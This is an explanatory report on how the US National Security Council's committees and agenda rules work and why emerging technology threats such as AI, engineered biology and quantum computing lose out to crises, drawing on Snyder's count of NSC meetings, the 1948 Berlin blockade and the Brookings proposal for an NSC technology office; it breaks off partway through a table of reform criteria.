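# Why emerging technology threats slip down the US security agenda, and how White House procedures can keep them in view

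## How an issue reaches senior national security officials

The National Security Council (NSC) is the formal body in which the heads of the main departments advise the US president on national security. Congress created it in 1947, and presidents have since built a staff and a hierarchy of committees beneath it. Questions that involve several departments normally move up through these committees before anyone decides them. Threats from new technology usually involve several departments, since an advance in AI or biology can concern the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the health department. How soon the government deals with such a threat depends partly on whether it reaches the committees' agenda, meaning the issues that senior officials take up in a given period. Officials may call many other issues important without ever taking them up.

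### The council and its staff

"NSC" can mean the council, the staff that supports it, or the process by which the White House works through disagreements between agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). By law, the council's members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy, and, more recently, the director of the White House pandemic office. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *The National Security Council* reminds incoming presidents that the council has no power to give the departments orders. The president decides, and the departments, which hold the legal powers, carry out the decision.

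The national security adviser runs the staff. The president chooses the adviser without Senate confirmation, and the job combines competing duties. Those listed in the White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024) include giving the president personal advice, organising the daily security briefing, carrying papers to and from cabinet members, and acting as the main channel for information in a crisis. Marco Rubio has held the job since spring 2025 while also serving as secretary of state. He began as acting adviser, and *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reports that he later received the full title.

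Most of the staff are detailees: career officials on loan from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, usually for one or two years. They bring their agencies' knowledge into the White House and give those agencies a contact there. Newcomers need 12 to 18 months to learn the work, according to Curlee's *The Purge* (2026), so a detailee on a one-year tour may leave before mastering it. At least five people will hold the same post before a threat ten years away arrives. Since the 2017 defence authorisation act, the law has capped policy staff at 200 but set no minimum. By June 2025, after the second Trump administration had dismissed most of the career staff, fewer than 50 policy experts remained. Curlee was among the officials the White House removed that spring, and her account is openly critical but unusually detailed.

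### From the working level to the president

Suppose a member of the NSC staff comes to believe that cheap machines for making DNA will, within ten years, let a small group build a dangerous virus. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) sets out the route this hypothetical concern would take. President Trump issued it on 20 January 2025 as National Security Presidential Memorandum 1, or NSPM-1. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the second Trump administration restarted the count, and the NSPM-1 of 2017 is an unrelated order on rebuilding the armed forces. Every president since George H. W. Bush has kept the four levels in the 2025 memorandum's structure.

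An issue first goes to an interagency policy committee, which the Trump administration calls a policy coordination committee. A member of the NSC staff, usually a senior director, chairs it, and the departments send officials at about the rank of assistant secretary. For the DNA machines, these might come from the health, defense, commerce and justice departments. The committee defines the problem, drafts options, and later monitors the implementation of its superiors' decisions. The national security adviser or the homeland security adviser, who leads on domestic threats, creates these committees in consultation with the White House chief of staff. NSPM-1 contains no rule for proposing topics at this level, so the chair and the higher committees choose them. How much these committees can decide on their own has varied. Under the Obama system, according to a 2011 National Defense University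 guide, committees at every level could make decisions, but only by consensus, and the chair could not break a tie.

Issues that the working level cannot settle go to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet under the principal deputy national security adviser. The deputies check that papers are ready for their superiors, decide what they can, and review how departments are carrying out earlier decisions. Avril Haines, who used to chair the committee, calls it the "workhorse" in the Obama Presidency Oral History, and according to the National Defense University guide, the deputies have historically made most of the government's policy decisions. Obama's directive also made them responsible for day-to-day crisis management, and they commonly met every day, so they might receive the virus paper after spending the morning on a hostage crisis or a coup.

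The Principals Committee is led by the national security adviser and brings together cabinet members without the president. Under NSPM-1, it can set priorities and issue guidance on matters that do not need the president, provided every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. Any voting member who thinks the president should consider a matter can send it to the full council. A disagreement on substance also goes to the council, but only if at least one member formally refuses to concur.

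The president chairs the full council, or names a cabinet-level official to do so in his absence, and the adviser draws up its agenda at the president's direction. Such meetings are fairly rare in most administrations. Kelly Adams-Smith, who helped manage the flow of papers and meetings as an NSC official from 2011 to 2013, cites the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as the kind of question that warranted a series of them. She says officials generally push decisions to the lowest possible level, so that only intractable issues rise. This saves the president's time, which is scarce. Obama spent 25 hours on his 2009 decision about whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, according to the historian John Gans. When they discussed the figure in *Is the NSC Unwell?*, Schneider, who was interviewing Gans, found it alarmingly small for so grave a choice, while Gans, who has spent years in the presidential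 files, thought it was an enormous amount of time.

Presidents also bypass the committees when it suits them, and since 2025 the chart has not matched practice well. Curlee wrote in July 2026 that regular meetings at assistant secretary level had stopped early in the term and never resumed, although cabinet members still met. A June 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, suggested that the NSC might regain some influence as Rubio moved trusted aides into it. If assistant secretaries are not meeting regularly, an issue like the DNA machines loses its usual route to senior officials, and someone has to raise it directly with a cabinet member.

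### Who may propose an item, and who decides

Under NSPM-1, any voting attendee of the full council, the Principals Committee or the Deputies Committee may propose an agenda item in advance. The national security adviser, or the homeland security adviser on homeland matters, decides whether to include it on the agenda of the Principals Committee or the full council, even though the president chairs the council. A deputy to one of these advisers decides for the Deputies Committee.

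Only voting members can propose agenda items. The Director of National Intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend as advisers without a vote, so the officials whose job is to warn of threats, including distant ones, have no formal right to put a warning on the agenda. They can still try to persuade a voting member or the national security adviser to add it. Obama's directive made the White House science adviser a regular invitee on science and technology topics, but the position does not appear in the 2025 lists.

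NSPM-1 gives members no appeal when the adviser turns down an item they have proposed. By contrast, a member who thinks the minutes misstate a decision may object in writing within three business days and, if that fails, appeal to the White House chief of staff. The adviser's judgement of what deserves the cabinet's time is therefore close to final, unless a member raises the matter with the president. Because Rubio holds both posts, he may propose an item as secretary of state and accept it as adviser, while the other departments depend on the goodwill of a colleague who runs a department of his own. Adams-Smith objects to the arrangement because an adviser should be an honest broker among the agencies, and because each job is more than full-time.

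### Why an issue needs a director

Before officials meet on a proposed issue, someone has to write a paper about it. Robert Cutler, who ran the council for President Eisenhower, argued in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that talk at the top is most fruitful when it addresses "a carefully-prepared paper, circulated and studied in advance". Without one, he thought, discussion tended not to "move the ball forward". He was replying to Eisenhower's complaint that meetings dwelt on the text at the expense of the issue, and he conceded the point. But neither man proposed to do without papers, and NSPM-1 still makes the council's executive secretary responsible for having them ready, with the help of the senior directors.

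Each senior director leads a directorate, a unit of the NSC staff responsible for a region or subject. The directors under them follow the intelligence, call working-level meetings, draft options and sometimes write to the president. An issue that falls squarely within a directorate has an advocate whose own success depends on advancing it, while an issue outside every directorate depends on people with other duties finding time for it. According to Curlee, nobody on the NSC staff worked on Africa in 2025. A department can still write its own paper and have its secretary propose the item, so an issue without a director can still advance, but with more difficulty. The lack of a director matters most for issues that no department is responsible for either.

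For Brookings' 2021 paper *How the NSC can better tackle emerging technology threats*, Brendan McCord and Zoe Weinberg interviewed more than 25 current and former officials and outside experts. They found that the NSC had split emerging technology among its cyber, defence policy and strategic planning directorates, with inconsistent coverage and no coherent strategy, and they proposed a directorate to bring the work together. The NSC's committees are also divided by subject. A list from the George W. Bush years in the National Defense University guide includes East Asia, Russia, arms control, space and pandemic influenza. In the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Tyranny of Crisis in National Security Planning*, US Navy commander Will Grenoble points out that such committees are organised by region or function, never by time horizon. The same official therefore handles both a field's immediate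 problems and its long-term planning. Grenoble also notes that each new committee competes for the same few decision-makers.

### Emerging is not the same as distant

An emerging technology threat is a danger that a still-developing technology creates or increases. The usual sources are AI, quantum computing and engineered biology. A long-horizon threat is one whose main harm is years away or has no known date, so no particular day requires action. Many threats are both, including the invented virus, and writers on the subject often treat the two categories as the same.

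New technology can cause immediate problems. Early in 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace over El Paso because the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had deployed new anti-drone technology without coordinating its use. Climate change, by contrast, will have its worst effects decades from now but is not a technology problem. McCord and Weinberg group it with pandemics and refugees among the transnational issues that a technology office would not cover. They also admit that "emerging technology" is a clumsy label, since a disinformation campaign may have more to do with a regional dispute than with any new tool.

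In November 2026 the White House announced that it was adding experts to its cyber teams and placing them under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. This shows that officials can attend to a technology when its harms are arriving daily, but it is little evidence of how they treat technologies without daily harms.

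### Four meanings of "deprioritised"

People who complain that Washington has deprioritised a threat may be describing any of four situations, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The first is that the officials who would have to act do not know about the threat. As vice president, Harry Truman did not know the critical details of the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the atomic bomb. Adams-Smith cites this among the failures that led Congress to create the NSC. Other parts of the government may know a great deal about the threat, as they did then. The obvious remedy is better intelligence, or better sharing of it.

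Officials may also know about a threat but not schedule a discussion of it, because the adviser has declined the item, nobody has written the paper, or the meeting keeps being postponed. In early 2025 the new senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart meetings between agencies, but according to Curlee, the White House chief of staff had the meetings suspended. Everyone there already knew about China, so more intelligence reports would have made no difference.

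Officials may also discuss a threat without reaching a decision. The consensus rules make this easy, because one determined department can hold out and a chair who cannot break the tie may ask for more study. NSPM-1 does require the minutes of the Principals and Deputies Committees to record "what was not decided". *National Security Decision Making in the Age of Technology* (2021) treats cyber security as a lesson in the consequences of delay and inaction. The United States adopted a more proactive cyber strategy in 2018 and was still suffering major breaches years later. Its author, Gary Corn, does not blame delay alone, and it would be hard to show that an earlier decision would have stopped any particular attack.

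Finally, officials may make a decision and then fail to fund it or carry it out. The council commands no department, so it relies on agencies with their own budgets and priorities. The Trump administration said that it wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that lawmakers heard at a November 2026 hearing that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and that within a week the White House announced several hundred new hires. Part of the earlier cut was deliberate, so the shortfall can't be attributed to neglect alone. But a log of White House meetings would not have included these staffing changes, so checking whether a decision took effect also requires looking at staffing and funding.

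## The case that crises crowd out everything else

People who study the NSC often blame crises when officials know about a threat but never schedule a meeting on it. Zoe Weinberg, co-author of the Brookings paper on technology threats, told Federal News Network that the NSC is "often fighting fires every day" and working on whatever is in the headlines. She described technology risks as "looming on the horizon", where they seldom seem most urgent. She and McCord therefore wanted any reform to make the White House recognise how urgent these threats are.

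Grenoble puts it more harshly in his Belfer Center paper, calling the NSC "addicted to crisis". He argues that officials knowingly sacrifice the future for the present because the system gives them no alternative. He therefore proposes new standing committees for long-range work rather than simply urging officials to think further ahead.

Neil Snyder, an army colonel and political scientist at the US Army War College, shares the worry. In *Tyranny of the Inbox*, Snyder (2025) counted what the council discussed over 45 years and estimated how much crises had displaced other business. Among the main statements of the view, only his includes such a count, so much of the case depends on how reliable it is.

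### How a crisis displaces other work

Only one person can make a president's decisions. In *Tyranny of the Inbox*, a podcast interview about the article of the same name, Snyder (2026) called this a chokepoint built into the system by design. The committees below the president also have few cabinet members and deputies, and a crisis takes up their time too.

Staff time is a second constraint. In a crisis, the people who would prepare papers on slower issues set those papers aside to work on the urgent one. Hiring more staff may not help much. Grenoble compares the demand for crisis support to a goldfish that grows to fit its bowl, because the demand expands until it occupies everyone available. He would therefore assign some staff to future issues and bar them from crisis work.

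Presidents also have political reasons to put crises first. Firm action abroad sometimes lifts a president's approval, which political scientists call the "rally round the flag" effect, though they disagree about when it occurs. A crisis that goes badly can do lasting damage, as the Iran hostage crisis did to Jimmy Carter's re-election campaign in 1980. Snyder (2024) argued in *Presidential attentiveness to international crises* that presidents weigh the likely gain against the risk of opposition. In a later article, he found that they took up more crisis items when their own party controlled Congress. A slow technical threat carries little political gain or risk, and few voters will reward a president for preventing the creation of a virus.

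Finally, putting off a slow issue does no visible harm that day. Snyder gives the example of a long-running negotiation, which a president can postpone or delegate without losing the eventual gains. He also quotes Henry Kissinger's warning that pressure tempts people in high office to believe "an issue deferred is a problem avoided; more often it is a crisis invited". Suppose the deputies are due to discuss the paper on DNA machines in March, and a coup pushes it to April. If the danger is ten years away, they have lost one month in 120, and almost anyone would have made the same choice. They can postpone the paper again in April and in May, and each delay will look reasonable at the time.

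This is plausible, and insiders' memoirs contain many examples. But memoirs tend to dwell on crises, and a former official will remember a coup better than a routine meeting on export controls. If crises strongly crowd out other issues, the records should also show that meetings that took up a crisis dealt with less other business.

### What Snyder counted

Snyder took his data from Robert Davis's published chronology of NSC meetings and checked it against other public lists. The chronology gives the topics of each meeting, such as "Greece" or "export controls", but not the minutes. Between September 1947 and January 1993, nine presidents held 1,010 formal meetings and took up 2,738 items. Each meeting covered between one and eleven items, with an average of 2.7. Snyder stopped at the end of George H. W. Bush's term because the government generally keeps such records secret for 25 years,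 and no later administration had a complete public set.

Snyder identified crisis items using the International Crisis Behavior dataset, an academic catalogue of episodes that combined a sudden threat with urgency and uncertainty. It contains 292 crises for the period, of which 47 directly involved the United States. For each meeting, a computer program searched the topics for keywords linked to any crisis under way at the time. The keywords for the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949 were "Berlin", "Germany", "Soviet" and "USSR". He counted any topic that matched as a crisis item and the rest as noncrisis items.

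He expected agendas to be longer when more crises were under way and when the president's party controlled Congress. His third hypothesis, about crowding out, is that a meeting that takes up a current crisis will include fewer noncrisis items than one that does not.

Simple averages can't settle this, because presidents ran the council so differently. Eisenhower's meetings averaged 3.5 items and Nixon's 1.1. If one president happened to have both long agendas and many crises, the two would appear to go together even if neither caused the other. Snyder therefore used a linear regression that gives each presidency, and each year in office, its own baseline. In simplified form, his fullest model of noncrisis business is:

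noncrisis items = baseline for the presidency + baseline for the year in office − 0.600 × C − 0.007 × N + controls

Here C is 1 if the meeting took up a current crisis and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of ongoing crises worldwide. The controls are the president's approval rating, whether a re-election campaign was under way, unemployment, inflation, whether the country was at war in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf, and the US share of world power.

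When a meeting took up a crisis, it dealt with about 0.6 fewer noncrisis items than the model would otherwise predict. Over the 236 such meetings, that comes to about 141 missing items, Snyder's headline figure. The standard error of the per-meeting estimate is 0.136, which implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 80 to 205 missing items in total. With only the baselines and a few other variables in the model, the estimate is nearer 0.5 items per meeting. Snyder also allowed for who was national security adviser, restricted the data to crises involving the United States, NATO or the Soviet Union, accounted for recurring flashpoints such as the Taiwan Strait, and tried a Poisson model, which is designed for counts. He reports that the result held each time, but he left those tables out of the article.

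Crises removed about 21 per cent of the other business at the 236 meetings. Those meetings dealt with 516 noncrisis items and would have dealt with about 657 if crises had not crowded out 141. All 1,010 meetings together dealt with 2,461 noncrisis items, so the overall loss was about 5 per cent of the 2,602 they would otherwise have dealt with, or three items a year.

In the interview, Snyder said that crises cause a "massive drop off" in everything else. His estimates fit that description fairly well for the meetings where presidents were handling a crisis, but poorly for the council's work as a whole. Losing three items a year might still matter a great deal if one of them was a warning about a new weapon, but nobody knows which items were lost.

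### The result depends on the comparison

The size of the effect, and even whether there is one, depends on which meetings serve as the benchmark. These are the raw averages from Snyder, before any statistical adjustment:

| Kind of meeting | Meetings | All items per meeting | Crisis items per meeting | Noncrisis items per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took up a current crisis | 236 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
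| Crisis under way, not taken up | 665 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| No crisis under way | 109 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

Meetings that discussed a crisis had about 0.4 fewer noncrisis items than other meetings held during crises, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Based on this raw gap, the total loss would be about 90 items instead of 141, or some 15 per cent of the noncrisis business at those meetings and 3.5 per cent overall. However, the meetings that discussed a crisis had no fewer noncrisis items than meetings in quiet periods.

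Snyder prefers to compare meetings within crisis periods. He thinks tense times raise a president's interest in national security generally, so a meeting on Berlin should be compared with one from a similar time that left Berlin out. This choice is sensible, also because quiet periods supply only 109 meetings and the raw averages don't account for which president was in office. But it narrows the claim. An official with a slow issue to raise would have found about as much room at a crisis meeting as at a meeting in calm times, but less than at other meetings in tense periods.

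Comparing days with and without a crisis gives a similar result. A crisis was under way somewhere on 14,855 of the 16,562 days in the study. On those days the council took up about 4.5 noncrisis items every 30 days, compared with about 4.1 on the remaining days. In the regression, too, the number of crises in the world was practically unrelated to the amount of noncrisis business. If crises crowded out other items at all, they did so only at the meetings where presidents discussed them.

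Even there, presidents made much of the room by lengthening the agenda. The average crisis meeting had 1.2 crisis items and 0.4 fewer other items, so three crisis items displaced about one other item. Snyder's adjusted estimate is 0.6 fewer other items, which means two crisis items displaced about one. A longer agenda can mean less time for each topic, and a rushed item counts the same in these data as one that took all afternoon. Snyder decided against measuring minutes because a short discussion may only mean that everyone agreed. That is true, but crises may still have shortened discussion of the items that stayed on the agenda.

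The estimate of 141 also assumes that all 236 meetings would have taken place without a crisis and covered more topics. If a president called an extra session to deal with a crisis, that session displaced nothing. Snyder found that the council met about once every 17 days whether or not a crisis was under way, which suggests that presidents did not usually add sessions. But his earlier research found that the council met more often when more military disputes were in progress, so some of the 236 meetings may have been extra.

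### How often presidents took up a crisis

The article's abstract describes current crises as "very likely to be discussed". But in its tables, only 236 of the 901 meetings held during a crisis (26 per cent) covered one. The text gives this share as a third. Crisis items made up 277 of all 2,738 items, or about a tenth.

Part of the explanation is that the dataset uses "crisis" much more broadly than White House staff do. Two or three crises were under way on a typical day, and fewer than one in six directly involved the United States, so many were other countries' disputes that no president needed to discuss. A low rate of attention to them does not contradict Weinberg's account of an NSC busy responding to emergencies, because the study measures a broader and milder set of events than she had in mind.

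"Noncrisis" includes every topic that failed to match a keyword, so the nine-tenths of presidents' agendas in that category did not necessarily go to long-range thinking. Budgets and routine reviews count as noncrisis, and some wartime business may too. During 1951 and 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, "Far East" appears at almost every meeting in *NSC Meetings*, a White House list of the council's topics under Truman. The method would have counted that label as noncrisis unless the crisis catalogue had a relevant episode under way and Snyder had included the phrase among its keywords. The noncrisis group was meant to represent slow issues, but it probably also included some urgent business that competed with them.

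Two other passages in the article disagree with its tables. Snyder writes that presidents averaged 3.4 "crisis-related" issues at meetings that took up a crisis, but 3.4 is the average for all issues, and the average for crisis issues is 1.2. He also writes that each additional crisis in the world was associated with about 10 per cent more crisis items. The coefficient is 0.102 items per meeting, and the average meeting had only 0.27 crisis items, so the increase is closer to 37 per cent. Neither error affects the estimate of 141, but readers who rely on the text will think that crises filled most of the agenda and that new ones hardly changed it.

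### What formal meetings leave out

Presidents often did not chair the council's meetings, although Snyder treats its formal agenda as the president's agenda because they do. According to the White House's *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*, Truman attended the first meeting and then only 10 of the next 55. He disliked the idea that Congress could legislate who advised him. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he missed only 7 of the remaining 71, so he was absent from about 50 of the 128 Truman meetings in the dataset. Eisenhower chaired 329 of 366 by the official count. Especially for the early years, the agendas show how the council used its time more directly than they show how the president used his.

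Other presidents deliberated largely outside formal meetings. Lyndon Johnson preferred his Tuesday lunches with senior advisers, and Nixon centralised policy with Kissinger. Nixon's 88 formal meetings covered only 96 items, so most can have had only one topic, which left little for a crisis to displace. Truman and Eisenhower, who had the longest agendas, together account for 63 per cent of all the items. The missing 141 may therefore come largely from their meetings, although Snyder does not publish separate estimates for each president.

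He acknowledges that he can't see informal discussions, and that his results might not hold after the Cold War. His data also leave out the lower committees, so they can't show whether work continued there during crises. In the interview, Snyder described that part of the system as "fairly resilient", because the committees and the specialists on the staff can keep working on other matters while the president deals with a crisis. If they carried on, a gap at the top would do limited damage, but the damage could be much greater than 5 per cent if the deputies were in crisis meetings as well.

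Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because what the council does or neglects to do can change how long a crisis lasts, and the crisis then shapes the next agenda. Snyder's models treat each meeting as independent of the others and include no measure of harm. When the interviewer asked him to name a deferred issue that had later become a crisis, he declined, explaining that his method can't follow a topic from one period to the next. He suggested instead that crises defer all issues at once. He also said, off the cuff, that the problem is probably getting worse, since crises may now be more common and the media can inflate them. That may be right, but his data end in January 1993.

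### Berlin before the blockade

Snyder begins his article with Berlin in 1948, a case he uses to suggest his theory rather than test it. After the Second World War the Allies divided the city among themselves, although it lay more than 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. On 22 December 1947 the CIA warned Truman that the Soviet Union would try to force the Western powers out by obstructing and harassing them. Soviet forces began interfering with trains in January. In February communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in March General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, cabled Washington that war might come "with dramatic suddenness". His warning soon reached the newspapers.

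The NSC met nine times between January and mid-June. *NSC Meetings* lists Greece, Italy, Palestine, China, Korea and nuclear matters among the topics of those meetings. "USSR" appears once, on 3 June, and Berlin and Germany do not appear at all. The entries are short labels, so members may well have discussed Berlin under a heading such as "Defense Policy". But nobody had made it an item of its own, even though officials knew about the threat.

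The Soviet Union completed the blockade on 24 June. Four days later the secretaries of state and defense met Truman and gave him three options: leave the city, continue supplying it by air, or prepare for war. He chose to stay. The council held its first meeting of the crisis on 1 July, and by early May 1949 it had met 25 times. Snyder counts 16 of those meetings as sessions on Berlin, but the list mentions the city for only 10. He counts the other six because they match his keywords "Germany" or "USSR". The list doesn't mention Berlin for any of the eight meetings between January and early May 1949, although the blockade was still in force. Berlin itself may have become less urgent once the airlift was working.

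These agendas also allow a small test of crowding out. The 16 meetings that match the keywords had an average of 2.6 other topics, and the remaining nine had 3.4. Snyder's theory predicts a gap in this direction, but most of it comes from three meetings with no other topics, on 22 July, 14 September and 14 October. Without them, the first average rises to 3.2. The White House may have added the 14 September meeting for Berlin and kept that week's regular meeting intact. The council usually met on Thursdays, and 14 September was a Tuesday. The next entry on the list covers atomic warfare, France, military assistance, intelligence and the budget. It is dated 16 July but appears between 14 and 30 September, so the date is probably a misprint for Thursday 16 September. The July and October meetings fell on Thursdays, so they are more likely to be cases where the crisis displaced other topics.

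Other emergencies do not fully explain why Berlin was missing from the agenda in the spring. Washington feared that the communists would win Italy's coming election, and Greece and Palestine were also urgent. Yet the agenda had space, since Italy is the only topic listed for 11 March, six days after Clay's cable, and defence policy is the only one for 23 March. General Omar Bradley, then army chief of staff, later blamed domestic politics and thought that Truman had never given Berlin "his fullest attention". Truman's approval was below 40 per cent that spring, his opponents controlled Congress, and he faced a fight for his own party's nomination.

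Domestic politics continued to compete for Truman's attention after the blockade began. In July, *Time* reported that he was giving most of his attention to a message he was preparing for Congress. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, July 23, 1948* (1948) begin with that message, before George Marshall, the secretary of state, explains the tension over Berlin. An election campaign, like a foreign crisis, can crowd out a foreign threat, but Snyder's count of crises would not capture this.

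Truman was paying attention to Berlin, however. He discussed it with Clay on 19 July, outside the council. Three days later he chaired the NSC meeting that agreed to add 75 large transport aircraft to the airlift, according to the State Department's *Record of Teletype Conference Between the Department of State and the Embassy* (1948). He had habitually kept his distance from the council, so the fact that it did not discuss Berlin in the spring is weak evidence about what he was thinking. Snyder himself finds the outcome hard to fault, since Truman avoided a war and won re-election. It is difficult to identify anything an NSC meeting on Berlin in April would have changed.

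An earlier omission did more obvious damage. *To Save a City* (Miller, 1998) recounts that the Western allies had no written agreement guaranteeing them access to Berlin by road, rail or canal. They had chances to negotiate one between 1944 and 1946, but other subjects took priority. Some officials assumed that having troops in the city guaranteed access, others that the Soviet Union would stay friendly or that the occupation would end soon. The gap caused no trouble for about two years. When Soviet harassment began in 1948, officials in Washington searched for a copy of the guarantee and discovered that it had never existed. Its absence allowed Moscow to claim that the allies were in Berlin only with Soviet permission.

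The four occupying powers had treated air routes differently because air traffic was an immediate problem. Aircraft from several countries were crowding the same sky, often at night or in poor visibility, so in November 1945 the powers approved three air corridors in writing. A written agreement on the roads might not have stopped Stalin, who wanted the Western powers out of Berlin. But Soviet officials could not dispute the air corridors, and the airlift flew through them.

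## The case for a dedicated technology office

In the spring of 1948, the National Security Council had room on its agenda for Berlin, but nobody added it. Crises can't fully explain such an omission, so some former officials look instead at how the White House divides its work. They argue that technology threats get lost because nobody on the NSC staff is assigned to follow them and too few people there understand the technology, so they want an office devoted to the subject. The most detailed proposal is in the 2021 Brookings paper by Brendan McCord, who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Zoe Weinberg, who had worked at Google and for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

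### Subjects without an owner

The Obama administration gave cyber security its own directorate, which Weinberg described to Federal News Network as "a great first step". But many technology threats are not cyber threats, and the officials she and McCord interviewed said the NSC staff dealt ad hoc with the others, such as quantum computing and blockchain. Interviewees also said the staff had too little technical expertise and few systematic ways to exchange information with companies.

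Contact with companies matters more than it used to. Government laboratories once produced most major advances in military technology, so some officials knew about them before the public did. McCord and Weinberg call such technologies "born secret". Many advances in machine learning are instead "born open", because researchers publish them on platforms that anyone can use. An NSC staff that relies on classified reports may therefore hear about them late.

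Stanford University's CISAC published the longer version of the study, *Emerging Technology & The Future of The National Security Council*, in December 2020. It calls the Obama and first Trump administrations' efforts commendable but describes the NSC as "still playing catch-up". According to Weinberg, everyone interviewed for the study thought the NSC had not got its handling of emerging technology quite right.

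That agreement deserves some weight because party loyalty is unlikely to explain it. The 26 people McCord and Weinberg thank include Avril Haines, a deputy national security adviser under Obama, and H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser under Trump. Interviews are also one of the few ways to learn how the staff divided its work, since most of the records are still secret.

But the Brookings paper attributes a view to only one of the 26 interviewees, and it does not report how many favoured each reform. It mentions "strong and differing opinions on every issue", so the interviewees agreed more on the problem than on the solution. It also does not name a threat that the NSC missed because no one was responsible for it. Some of those consulted were natural candidates for the jobs under discussion, and specialists often think their field needs more specialists. Their advice may still have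 been excellent. Tarun Chhabra, for example, later became the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

Practitioners' views on staffing probably also depend on what they are asked. They want more people working on technology when that is the subject, but when asked about the NSC in general, they complain that it has too many staff. An Atlantic Council study of the NSC also drew on interviews, and its leading observation was that the staff had grown to a size never seen in the council's first five decades.

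### The plan that nobody had to write

Better evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and has reviewed the government's plans for quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects government files and financial systems. According to GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity*, some experts in November 2024 expected one within 10 to 20 years. Foreign governments can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have the machine, so part of the damage may begin long before one exists.

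GAO found three goals in the official documents: to set standards for new encryption, to move federal systems onto it, and to encourage the rest of the economy to prepare. None of the goals had performance measures, and the one for the wider economy had no milestones. GAO attributed such gaps partly to the fact that no single organisation was responsible for the whole strategy. A 2022 law required the White House budget office to plan for federal systems. The office did so, and roughly estimated that moving the most important ones by 2035 would cost $7.1 billion. The law did not require a plan for banks or power companies, so the office did not make one, and nobody else was responsible for doing so.

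This supports McCord and Weinberg's diagnosis without relying on anyone's memory, but it complicates their remedy, because setting up an office does little about a threat until someone assigns the threat to it. Congress had already created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021, and GAO thought it well placed to lead. The office neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation, which GAO repeated in testimony in June 2025. Later, GAO's *Quantum Computing* also found gaps in the broader national quantum strategy. This time GAO asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to fix them, and OSTP took no position either.

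The delay may prove harmful. *Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 two research teams lowered the public estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break codes. For one particular design, one team put the minimum at 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. GAO's range of 10 to 20 years may therefore be too long.

### Technologists down the hall

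Christopher Kirchhoff, who worked on strategic planning for Obama's NSC staff, is more concerned with where technical experts sit. In *Looking Back to Go Forward* (2020), he observes that the people who best understand a disruptive technology are often furthest from the planners and economists who shape decisions. Cabinet members routinely include lawyers and economists in their inner circles, but scientists appear only occasionally. He adds that economic and security analysis of a future technology too often come together only in the Situation Room, the White House's crisis centre, when it is too late for careful trade-offs. If he is right, a crisis may finally bring the right people together, even as it crowds out their work.

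In one of Kirchhoff's examples, White House staff visited the State Department's Global Engagement Center in 2016, when it was trying to counter Islamic State propaganda online. Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer and a former Google vice president, led the group. Within ten minutes, he writes, they could see that the centre would not succeed. Its measures of social media engagement were flawed, and its main dashboard did not update in real time, a basic practice at internet companies. The centre was already an office dedicated to the problem, but it lacked people who understood the technology. It also lacked money, and privacy law barred it from tracking Americans' public accounts.

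His larger example is 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which run on radio frequencies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission manages civilian frequencies, and an agency in the Commerce Department manages those that the armed forces and other federal bodies use. Neither had much incentive to look for the best division between civilian and federal use. As a result, American companies had to develop 5G on a band where signals travel a shorter distance, while China and most other countries used the more suitable middle band. By 2020 China had 15 times as many 5G base stations as the United States, or about three and a half times as many per person.

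Kirchhoff compares this to ordering the use of Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS, when the government's own experts knew VHS was better. On his account, the government had the expertise but lacked someone who could weigh military against commercial needs. An NSC technology office could have written that paper and brought it to the deputies years earlier, but it could not have ordered the Pentagon to give up frequencies or an independent regulator to reassign them. Kirchhoff does not say whether or when the NSC took up the question, so officials may have noticed the 5G problem but failed to decide what to do about it.

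Smith argues that an organisation needs a technologist in the room "to know when you need a technologist at the table". Calling in an expert works only if the generalists recognise that a question is technical. If the deputies discuss a trade deal on laboratory equipment without a biologist present, they may not realise that one category includes the cheap DNA machines, and so may not ask for a biologist. Similarly, the staff of the Global Engagement Center could have asked for help with their dashboard, but they didn't know anything was wrong with it.

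She would recruit people from industry for "term tours" of one to three years, so that they return before their knowledge goes stale. But a technologist who stays only one year, like a one-year detailee, might leave before mastering the NSC's work. Tours of two or three years seem a better compromise.

Kirchhoff's account does not independently support the Brookings study. McCord and Weinberg consulted him and quote one of his memos, and the notes to Schulman and Riikonen (2021), in *Trust the Process*, list two documents that he and Weinberg wrote together or with others. Kirchhoff and Weinberg were also both fellows at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Kirchhoff cites Schmidt's warnings about 5G.

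### Six criteria for a reform

McCord and Weinberg set six criteria for what a reform should achieve before they proposed any new posts. The table lists each criterion with the failure it guards against and the part of their plan that does most to meet it.

| A reform should | Failure it guards against | Part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the urgency of technology threats | Emergencies push them aside | A deputy national security adviser for technology |
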